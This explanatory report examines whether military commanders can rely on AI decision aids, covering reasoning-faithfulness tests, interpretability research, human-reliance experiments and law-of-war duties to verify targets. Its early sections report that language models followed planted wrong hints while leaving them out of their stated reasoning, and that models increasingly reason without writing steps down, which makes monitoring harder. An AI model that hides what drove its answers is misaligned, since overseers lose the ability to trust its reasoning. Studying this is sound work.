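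In 2025 Anthropic stopped relying on hint tests because it thought its newer models hardly used the hints. Redwood Research reran the test in 2026 on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed wrong hints at least sometimes. The newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints in their reasoning.

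Redwood could see only summaries of the newest models' reasoning, which could have left out mentions of a hint. It also couldn't reproduce Anthropic's results for DeepSeek-R1, and found that an older AI judge rated the same transcripts as much less faithful than a newer one did. An automated system ran most of the work, and its human supervisor was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions. The evidence seems strong enough to reject the idea that the problem has gone away, but not to rank the models.

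Another way to test reasoning is to check whether the answer depends on each written step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that for most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to reach the answer. The figure for OpenAI's o4-mini was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks, but only 24% on a set of medical questions. A model whose answers usually depend on its written reasoning may therefore still write mostly unnecessary steps on a new kind of task.

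*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests whether models' stated reasoning is faithful without planting hints, partly by asking logically opposed questions. A staff could run a similar check in a few minutes. If an aid answers yes to both "Is the northern route safer than the southern?" and "Is the southern route safer than the northern?", and gives a fluent argument each time, at least one of those arguments can't be a good reason to choose a route.

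### What silence is worth

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible, since any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that imperfect reasoning can still be very informative for someone watching for bad behaviour. If the reasoning does mention that the colonel's note determined the answer, the staff have learned something useful.

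The trouble comes when the text doesn't mention the note. Suppose the note changed the answer in 20 of 100 assessments, and the reasoning admits this a quarter of the time. Then 5 assessments mention it and 95 don't, and 15 of those 95 were affected. Reading an assessment that doesn't mention the note lowers the chance that it mattered only from 20% to about 16%. If the reasoning admitted the influence nine times in ten, the chance would fall to about 2%. (Both figures assume that the reasoning never blames the note wrongly.)

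An explanation method therefore has its own error rate, which the commander's manual would need to list along with the test conditions and the model version. The manual should also state how the testers decided what counted as an acknowledgement, because that decision alone can change the rate by more than ten percentage points.

### Tracing the computation

All these tests of written reasoning compare inputs and outputs. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports a criticism by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests measure whether outputs are consistent rather than how the model works inside. Interpretability researchers try to study those inner workings directly.

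Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, from 2025, trains a "replacement model", in which more readable components stand in for part of the original network. It then draws a graph for a single prompt, showing how the prompt's words activated these components, how the components affected each other and how they led to the next word of output. According to the documentation for *circuit-tracer*, a free tool that draws these graphs, the graphs include "error nodes", which represent whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. Researchers test a graph by changing a component's value and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

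Of the methods covered here, circuit tracing comes closest to explaining a particular answer. A graph might show a path from the colonel's note to the word "withdraw" that the written reasoning left out. But Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps. The replacement model may also reach the same word by a different route from the original, which is why the interventions are needed. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other groups have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia. People still have to interpret the graphs. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* attempts to automate this, but its evidence comes only from a small model and short factual prompts.

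Researchers took up replacement models partly because a network's individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Work published in October and November 2026 challenges that impression. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on the thresholds chosen.

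In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output, which is closer to what a commander would want to know. One neuron has triggers that look unrelated, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, but it helps produce the name "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but most of them had some readable connection to that fact.

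Descriptions of neurons can be wrong too. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write them. Given a description, an AI judge could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, but this is a fairly easy test. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activity with a simulation based on the descriptions. The simulation reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neurons off.

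The main obstacle for a commander is the amount of detail in a full explanation. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token (a word or part of one) so that its predictions stay almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. At the higher figure, a 500-token intelligence summary would involve 143 million neuron activations. Only software could condense that into a few sentences, and somebody would then have to test whether those sentences accurately described how the model produced the summary.

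*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that may provide a shorter readout. It shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, and it has uncovered reasoning that the output didn't contain. But all of these methods require access to the model's internals, which a contractor may refuse. Outsiders also don't know whether the neuron findings apply to the leading companies' unpublished designs (testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

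The prospects for explaining an output are better with a vehicle recogniser. Cammarata retrained an old image network with a more modern architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. An engineer with a recogniser like that might well find a neuron that responds to escort vehicles and measure how much it contributed to identifying a particular object as a launcher. With good software this could perhaps take minutes, although nobody seems to have demonstrated it on a military aid.

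For language models, the most realistic use of explanations at present is to investigate what went wrong after a failure. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. If this continues, written reasoning will become a worse guide to how decision aids reach their answers as the aids become more capable.

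### Models that need no separate explanation

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain opaque models and instead use models they can understand directly, such as short lists of rules. Her main reason was that a separate explanation can't match the model in every case, because one that did would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. If an explanation is wrong a tenth of the time, users can't tell which cases it gets wrong. Rudin also denied that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past offences.

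Some military data consists of measurements that are meaningful by themselves, such as mileage, temperature and oil pressure. An aid that predicts engine failures from these could well be a short set of rules, and an army should probably try this before it buys a neural network. Images and intelligence reports are harder. A single pixel, for example, means nothing by itself. One design that Rudin favours compares parts of a new picture with stored examples, so the screen could show "this looks like that launcher tube". But a network still calculates the likeness, and its measure of similarity may not match an analyst's judgement.

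Some AI systems are designed so that people can see part of how they produce an output. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier built so that people can interpret what each patch of a picture contributes. The maps of these contributions changed greatly when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, as they should if they reflect what it has learned. For language models, Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a program, which a computer then runs to get the answer. A staff officer could therefore check a march-time calculation line by line. However, the translation can still be wrong, and it is hard to see what program could determine whether an enemy will withdraw.

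There will also be cases where the opaque model is more accurate. In the winter trial, the recogniser made 40 false alarms in 800 calls over open ground. Suppose a readable alternative made 80. It would be the better choice only if its readability let people catch at least 41 more false alarms than they would with the opaque model, without rejecting too many real launchers. An army would need experiments with users to find out whether people do catch more errors with a readable model, because it can't assume this from the design.

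### Checking the answer instead

A citation implies two claims that are easy to confuse. Suppose a summary reads "launcher seen at the tree line, report 14". The first claim is that report 14 supports the sentence, which anyone can check by opening the report. The second is that the model wrote the sentence because of report 14. To test that, the staff would have to remove the report and run the summary again, and even then the model could write the same sentence from another report with the same content. Some software finds its citations after the model has written the text, in which case the second claim is false.

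For a factual statement, the first claim is usually enough. If a patrol did see a launcher at the tree line, it makes little difference whether the model relied on the patrol's report or the colonel's note. Similarly, if an aid shows an analyst an enlarged image of the vehicle beside reference photographs of launchers and crane lorries, the analyst can judge the likeness without knowing which pixels the network used. Even a heat map that failed the 2018 checks might help by pointing to the right part of the image.

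Checking citations doesn't catch omissions. If the aid cites three reports that point to a withdrawal and leaves out two that don't, every citation is accurate but the overall picture is wrong. Asking the aid for the strongest evidence against its answer takes little time and may reveal the other two reports.

Checking also doesn't help when the evidence doesn't exist yet. An officer can confirm that the enemy moved fuel trucks west yesterday, but not that the enemy will withdraw tomorrow. For a forecast or a plan, the commander can verify the cited facts but must still judge whether they support the conclusion, as with a briefing from a staff officer whose motives are unknown. If the aid was following the colonel's note, the commander could verify every cited fact without detecting the note's influence. The surest way to find out is to delete the note, ask again and see whether the answer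 changes.

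## Which kind of knowledge helps people catch an aid's errors?

A faithful explanation doesn't help a commander if people accept the same wrong answers with it as without it, and a manual entry about the aid's reliability doesn't help if officers ignore it. Researchers have tested how people use both kinds of information for more than twenty years. Their participants include students, online workers, pilots, doctors and a few soldiers, but hardly any commanders.

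### Measuring reliance

Someone using a decision aid can accept a wrong output (*overreliance*) or reject a right one (*underreliance*). Experimenters therefore need two figures: the share of right outputs that people accept, a, and the share of wrong outputs that they reject, r. If there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong one leaves the right one, the joint accuracy of the person and the aid is

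p × a + (1 − p) × r,

where p is the accuracy of the aid alone.

Suppose an aid sorts 100 vehicles into launchers and other vehicles, and gets 80 right. Three invented officers review its answers:

| Officer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| Wary | 60 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76% |
| Selective | 76 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 88% |

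The wary officer catches the most errors, but is less accurate overall than the one who never checks. The selective officer raises accuracy by eight points. But if that officer kept the same habits with an aid that was right 95% of the time, joint accuracy would be about 93%, slightly worse than the aid alone. When an aid is more accurate, a reviewer can reject fewer of its right answers before joint accuracy falls below the aid's own.

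*Complementarity* means that the person and the aid together are more accurate than either one alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains why this is a better test than comparing people with and without an aid. People who are less accurate than the aid can improve just by following it every time, which raises the question of why, apart from legal and ethical reasons, they are involved at all.

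Joint accuracy also counts every mistake equally. If most of the aid's errors came from labelling lorries as launchers, a commander might reasonably prefer the wary officer in a village.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

The most relevant military experiments concern a device that helps infantry tell friend from enemy. A unit on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If nothing replies, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder isn't working. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises experiments on simulated versions of this device for a Canadian defence project.

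Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, who ran the first two, needed a way to say how much reliance was appropriate. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell enemies from friends (*sensitivity*) from how readily they fire (*response bias*). The best response bias depends on how common enemies are, how reliable the device is and what each kind of mistake costs. In a simple version, a soldier who gets no reply should fire only if

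likelihood ratio > (harm of shooting a friend / harm of sparing an enemy) ÷ odds of an enemy given no reply,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the soldier's own observations are if the figure is an enemy than if it is a friend.

Suppose half the figures are enemies and half are friends, and shooting a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy. If a fifth of the friends' transponders fail, the odds after no reply are 5 to 1 that the figure is an enemy, so the soldier should fire only if the other evidence is more than twice as likely for an enemy as for a friend. If half of them fail, the odds are 2 to 1, and that evidence must be more than five times as likely for an enemy. A soldier who fires equally readily with both devices is relying too much on the worse one, too little on the better one, or both. The experimenters could measure the gap between each participant's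 actual bias and the best one.

In the first experiment, participants had difficulty estimating the device's reliability. When the researchers told them the true figure, they trusted and relied on the device appropriately. Their reliance followed their trust in the device more closely than it followed their beliefs about its reliability, so an officer might read a figure in a manual, believe it and still not act on it. The second experiment changed how the device was activated and how it gave feedback, which affected participants' trust but generally not their reliance.

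A third experiment, by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, tested how to display reliability. Participants became better at telling friend from enemy when a graphic faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the device more appropriately when the screen combined its reliability with its identification instead of showing the two separately. Bryant gives the direction of these results but not their size. Still, the results suggest that an aid should show its record for woodland beside the launcher label rather than leave it in the manual.

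A single overall figure may achieve much less. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then an explanation. The researchers told them that the AI had previously been right about 76% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose substantially when they saw the AI's answer, but only to 49.8%. If the AI did as well on these questions as it had before, they would have done far better by copying its answers.

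With each extra point of confidence in their first answer, participants' odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42%. Someone with an even chance of switching would have a 37% chance if they were one point more confident, and a 25% chance if they were two points more confident. The test statistics imply that there were only about 27 participants, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the drop is large.

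### Can people learn the failure regions themselves?

An army might hope that officers will learn an aid's weaknesses by using it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of learning in *Beyond Accuracy*, using the Marvin game from the experiment on software updates. Workers again gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one.

Workers did learn. One played a version in which Marvin failed on small circles. After losing money, this worker began to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost more money on small blue ones before realising that the colour didn't matter. Most of the worker's mistakes came before round 45.

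Workers learned Marvin's failures more easily when they followed a simple pattern. For example, workers scored higher when Marvin failed only on red squares than when it failed on both red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the objects gained visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider, and a drone picture has far more features than any object in the game.

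Bansal and colleagues also varied how cleanly the pattern separated right answers from wrong ones. When Marvin erred only inside the failure region, but not every time, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over the rounds. When Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the region and 15% outside it, that share stayed close to half throughout.

The payoffs may explain why this version was so hard. Accepting the aid's answer outside the region earned an average of only one cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), and a worker who occasionally lost 16 cents there could easily conclude that no kind of object was safe. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 workers in each condition, to exclude people who weren't really trying. Some of those removed may have been trying but failing to learn, which would make the results a little too favourable.

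Real aids mostly resemble the hard version. The recogniser in the winter trial was wrong on 5% of its launcher calls in the open and 40% of those in snow or partial cover. In 25 typical calls, an officer would see about three false alarms, one in the open and two in snow or partial cover. The three false alarms might have other things in common, such as the vehicles' colour or the time of day. Testers with 1,000 recorded calls can find the pattern, so an army should tell its officers about it instead of waiting for them to discover it.

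Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers should sometimes give up a little accuracy to make an aid's errors predictable to people. Suppose one aid is right on 90 of 100 calls and makes all ten errors among the 20 calls made in snow, while another is right on 92 and makes its eight errors at random. If the staff can check 20 calls and catch every error among them, they can check the first aid's snow calls and correct all ten errors. With the second aid, they would catch fewer than two errors on average and end up with about 94 right answers.

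*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short accounts of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases, much like the entries in the commander's manual. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues automated the writing of such advice in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). Their software places past cases on a numerical map, with similar cases close together, and looks for areas where people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model describes each area and refines the description by comparing cases inside and outside it. New users learn the resulting rules before they start work.

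In user studies on detecting objects in images and answering questions, this training could make people and AI more accurate together. The method sensibly looks for mistakes in people's reliance as well as in the AI's output. If officers already double-check every call in snow, a rule telling them to do so adds nothing, and the training time would be better spent on a failure they haven't noticed.

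### Confidence that changes with the case

A manual can give a rate for woodland, but an aid's confidence score can change from one vehicle to the next. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether seeing an aid's changing confidence helps. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network helping them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

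The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it wasn't working. This is some of the best evidence on the subject, because the participants were professionals doing a realistic version of their own job. The confidence display improved their flying by giving them a better idea of when to doubt the aid's advice, even though it didn't explain the reasons for that advice.

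Showing people an aid's confidence helps only if that confidence falls when the aid performs worse. In the Air Force's target-recognition program, it didn't fall, so a display like the pilots' would have encouraged analysts to trust wrong answers.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports another icing experiment. Nine pilots flew without an aid, nine had a *status display*, which shows the problem, and nine had a *command display*, which shows the pilot what to do. Accurate information from either display helped. When the information was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than those without an aid, especially pilots with the command display.

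Nine pilots per group is very few, but the result makes sense. A pilot who receives a wrong description still has to choose a response, and may notice while doing so that something doesn't fit. By the same logic, an aid that recommends a strike may be riskier than one that only labels the launcher, even if both are wrong equally often.

### Telling people why the aid might fail

Explanations have a more mixed record. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) showed students slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked them whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid. Students who had learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when this was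 unwarranted.

The explanation gave these students a little mechanism-level understanding of the aid. They could have used it to work out which slides were likely to fool the aid, but it seems mainly to have made the errors look excusable. This helps if the aid is good and people would otherwise give up on it after one silly mistake. A commander with a poor aid would be better off without such an explanation, or with one that also gave the aid's error rate.

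In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations of individual answers on three datasets, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

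Earlier studies had found that explanations improved joint accuracy, but only when the AI was more accurate than both the people and the best team. The formula for joint accuracy shows how this could happen even if nobody's judgement improved. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and people accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Their joint accuracy is 74%. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by ten points, joint accuracy rises to 80%, but people catch fewer errors and do no better than the AI alone. Joint accuracy hides this, so studies need to report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones.

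In the 2026 experiment, participants saw explanations only after they had seen the AI's answer. Their accuracy barely changed, from 49.8% to 48.8%, but *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that their confidence increased. For a commander, this could be worse than no effect, because greater confidence may make checking the answer again seem unnecessary.

### When explanations do help

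*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) argues that people often choose to ignore explanations because reading them isn't worth the effort. Across five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How much they overrelied on it depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were and how much money they could earn. Explanations reduced overreliance in some of these conditions.

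An explanation helps people catch errors in a maze task because it makes the answer quick to verify. Finding the way out of a large maze takes a while, but a person can soon check a proposed route by tracing it and looking for walls. A heat map on a vehicle doesn't make the answer quick to verify, because an analyst who sees a red patch over the cylinder must still decide whether the cylinder is a launch tube. *Beyond Accuracy* makes the related point that inspecting an explanation can take as long as doing the task from scratch.

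A simplified version of the argument is that checking is worthwhile when

e × c × L > k,

where e is the chance that the aid is wrong, c is the chance that a check would reveal it, L is the loss from acting on the error and k is the cost of the check. Error rates and explanations affect different parts of this. The manual's entry for the conditions supplies e, and a good explanation lowers k or raises c.

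Suppose a check of the winter recogniser's answer takes three minutes and catches half of the false alarms. For vehicles in the open, officers would need an average of 40 checks, or two hours, to catch one false alarm. In snow or partial cover, they would need five checks, or 15 minutes. If the screen showed the vehicle beside reference photographs and this cut each check to one minute, the times would fall to 40 minutes and five minutes. An officer would need the error rates to know where to spend the time, and without the photographs each check would take three times as long.

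*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) provides the clearest evidence that explanations help in military planning. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended a first and a second plan. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency about the agent, which was wrong in three of the eight at every level. As transparency increased, participants performed better without taking longer to respond or having a greater workload.

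Trust also increased. That would be a bad sign by itself, since the agent was wrong equally often at every level. But a general increase in trust doesn't explain the better performance very well, because someone who always accepted the first plan would have been right on only 15 of the 24 missions.

The source of the errors probably explains much of the difference between this result and the experiments where explanations failed. The agent's plans were wrong because they did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. A participant who had that information and could see the basis for the plan had a good chance of noticing the conflict. The prisoner's story about the decoy transmitter is the same kind of information. An explanation helps much less when the user has only the information the aid has.

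Nine errors in 24 missions is also a lot, so participants had a strong reason to read what the agent showed them. With a more reliable aid, people would probably check each plan less closely and might miss the rare errors.

### Are people and AI better together?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. According to MIT Sloan, where two of the three work, combinations of humans and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations were more likely to succeed when the humans alone were better than the AI, and in tasks that involved creating content.

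The AI may still have made people more accurate. If an analyst alone is right 70% of the time, an aid alone 90% and the two together 85%, the aid has helped the analyst a great deal, but the combination still counts as a loss because it is less accurate than the aid alone. An army that requires a person to approve every strike cannot choose the aid alone, so it also needs to know how the pair compares with an unaided person. But it should not assume that the reviewer removes errors, since in this example adding the reviewer to the aid produces five more errors per hundred answers.

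The joint accuracy formula would predict this pattern. People who are better than the AI have a reasonable chance of recognising its mistakes, but those who are worse will often reject a right answer in favour of their own wrong one, as the confident participants in the 2026 experiment did.

Professionals seem to have this problem too. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. This is a modest reason to let an analyst examine the picture of the vehicle in the valley along with the label, rather than pass the label up a chain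 of people who never see the picture.

The same article describes interviews in which clinical professionals called explanations essential for maintaining trust, especially when they disagreed with the AI. The experiments give some reason for caution here, because people may want explanations and still catch no more errors with them. Trust is also a poor measure of success when the aid might be wrong.

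Combining human and AI answers, without asking anyone to decide whom to trust, has produced a more encouraging result. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that included both people and AI were significantly more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made systematically different errors.

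Combining judgments can improve accuracy substantially when people and an aid make different errors. If two analysts and an aid are each right 80% of the time about whether a vehicle is a launcher, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all three make the same errors, that figure stays at 80%. Analysts are more likely to make different errors from the aid if they look at the picture before seeing its label. This won't always work. Byun and Wilder found that people and AI made very similar errors on one set of forecasting questions, and two analysts are not always available before the vehicle leaves.

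### From the experiment to the headquarters

None of these experiments tested commanders with a language-model planning aid. Several used students or online workers, who had no professional knowledge of the task. An experienced imagery analyst may well catch errors that a student would miss. But the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study were experts, and on average the AI didn't help them.

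The tasks were also short and had clear right answers. A worker who doubted Marvin could press a button and get the correct answer for free. A commander who doubts an aid can send the drone for another pass, but that takes time, may not settle the question and gives a real launcher the chance to fire. Many plans also have no known right answer to score a commander against.

Feedback is probably the largest difference between the experiments and the field. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* explains that people who see the correct response after each case can better judge the accuracy of both their own decisions and the AI's advice. Marvin's users saw the correct response immediately but still could not learn the messier error patterns. Commanders may wait weeks for feedback, so the experiments in which people learned from experience probably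 overstate what officers would learn in the field. The results from telling people the error rates beforehand should carry over somewhat better, because that method depends less on feedback.

The effect of higher stakes is harder to predict. Money affected overreliance in the maze studies, so a commander responsible for lives might check more carefully than someone playing for cents. Danger may also change what people see. In another Canadian experiment that Bryant describes, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village with no decision aid. When their instructions warned of a general threat, they reported more hostile contacts, and there were signs that they mistook more friends and civilians for enemies. That threat was only a written warning before a computer game, which is very mild compared with rocket fire the day before.

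Some experiments have used more realistic conditions. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 soldiers wearing goggles that dimmed their vision fired live rounds, using an identification system that was either 100% or 60% reliable. But such experiments are small and expensive, and they test riflemen rather than the people who approve strikes.

Military exercises could provide better evidence, but they are often run for other purposes. The Canadian project had money for a field experiment but found no suitable exercise. In the one it considered, the forward air controllers, who were among the key decision-makers in identifying targets, were helping to run the event and so produced no data.

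A staff college could run a useful version of this test without a field exercise. It could give one group of officers the aid's error rates for each set of conditions, give another group explanations of each call, and plant wrong calls among the right ones. A third group could receive both kinds of information. If every decision were independent, the college would need about 94 wrong calls per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 40% and 60% of the errors. If each officer saw ten wrong calls, and the correlation between the same officer's decisions was 0.1, 18 officers per group would be enough. The organisers should withhold the right answers until the end, since officers in a war usually wouldn't learn them sooner, and should count the launchers that each group wrongly dismissed as well as the errors it caught.

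## What do the law of war and military policy require a commander to know?

A commander who approves a strike has the same legal duties whether a scout or software found the target. The main duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It has more than 170 parties, but the US and Israel are not among them. According to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the rules on the conduct of hostilities also exist in customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty. The US and Israeli governments accept that attackers must take feasible precautions and must not cause excessive civilian harm, although they dispute some of the detail.

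### Verifying the target

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are military. States commonly take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Quéguiner, writing in the ICRC's law journal, treats feasibility as a limit on the attacker's precautions in general. Article 57 sets no minimum accuracy rate, so an aid's accuracy alone can't determine whether relying on it is lawful.

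The same error rate can be acceptable for one attack and not for another, depending on what further checks are feasible. Suppose the aid reports a launcher on open ground, where its launcher calls are right 95% of the time. If the drone can take a second look in two minutes without endangering anyone, the commander should order it, because the check is feasible and one in 20 such calls is wrong. If the vehicle is already raising a missile, there may be no time for a second look, and the aid's label and record may be the best evidence available.

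A commander need only do the checking that is feasible, but weak evidence remains weak even when no further checking is feasible. Under Protocol I, attackers who are in doubt must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house or school is not in military use. The Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual in 2023 to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Nobody has set a numerical threshold for how much doubt rules out an attack. Still, a commander who struck a vehicle in snow based only on the aid's label, knowing that two in five such labels are wrong, would struggle to argue that there was no real doubt.

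What a commander must verify also depends on what makes the target a military objective. Some things are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and missile launchers, while others become so through their use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the strike. A recogniser that identifies buses perfectly can't tell whether this one is still in military use. An error rate therefore measures something close to what the commander must verify about a launcher, but not about the bus, for which the commander needs recent facts about how that particular bus is being used.

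Article 57 requires a commander to verify a target, but not to understand the software. A second drone pass that shows a crane arm would satisfy this duty, even if it doesn't reveal why the aid labelled the object a "launcher". But if the screen can show in five seconds that the label depended on a radio intercept, and the staff know about decoy transmitters, then checking the reason is also a feasible way to verify the target. This applies only to explanations that someone has tested for faithfulness.

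The number of targets affects how much human checking is feasible, though perhaps less than it seems. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) repeats a Washington Post report that the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Spending ten minutes checking each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, which is seven people working round the clock. An army that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can probably find a few dozen analysts, so the speed of its software would not be enough to excuse skipping the checks.

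### Weighing the harm

Attackers must also follow the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage they anticipate. Because the rule depends on what attackers expect, statistics are clearly relevant to it. An aid might estimate how many people are in a house from its size and the time of day, and testers could compare its estimates with what investigators later found.

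Such an average is only a starting point. If three people usually sleep in each house, but families from the next village moved into this street yesterday, the commander should expect more than three. The military advantage also depends on the case. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a town is worth more than destroying one that has run out of missiles, but a recogniser gives both the same label.

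The commander first needs good enough grounds to believe that the vehicle is a launcher, and only then weighs the harm to people nearby. If doubt about the target's identity were part of that weighing, even a 30% chance of destroying a valuable launcher might appear to outweigh the deaths of a lorry's crew. The duty to verify would then disappear whenever the stakes were high, and a commander could knowingly attack vehicles that were probably civilian.

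Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A commander can't tell from an error rate measured in an earlier trial that a civilian has just walked into view, so a person or another system has to keep watching.

When an attacker can gain a similar military advantage from any of several objectives, Article 57 requires attacking the one likely to cause the least danger to civilians. A commander who sees only a planning aid's recommended plan can't apply this rule, because doing so means comparing the expected civilian harm of each serious alternative.

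### What a reasonable commander would have known

In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. To judge whether an attack was proportionate, it asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers usually call this the *reasonable commander* standard and apply much the same idea to verifying targets.

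Under this standard, a commander's decision is not judged in hindsight. A commander who attacked a vehicle that turned out to be a crane lorry may have acted lawfully if the aid had identified it as a launcher, the aid's record in those conditions was excellent, a second look confirmed the identification and nothing seemed odd. An honest, reasonable mistake of fact is generally not a war crime.

But the "reasonable use" standard can also count against commanders. If the manual warns that the aid is unreliable in snow and it is snowing, that warning is part of the available information. So is a notice that the software has changed since the last trial. A commander who ignored these warnings would be in a worse legal position than one whose army had never tested the aid. This creates a slightly perverse incentive, because an army could reduce its commanders' legal risk by testing less.

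A reasonable commander probably would not rely heavily on an aid with no known record. The commander could treat its answer the way an intelligence officer treats a tip from an unknown informant, as a reason to look. The army has responsibilities too. The Patriot crews who killed friendly aircrew in 2003 had not had a proper warning that the system confused aircraft with missiles. Civilian protection was not at issue in that case, but suppose an army hid a similar weakness from a commander who then struck a bus. The commander's decision might be reasonable on the information available, but the state would still have failed to take a feasible precaution.

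### Reviews and tests before use

Article 36 of Protocol I applies much earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The US is not bound by the article but has its own policy of reviewing weapons.

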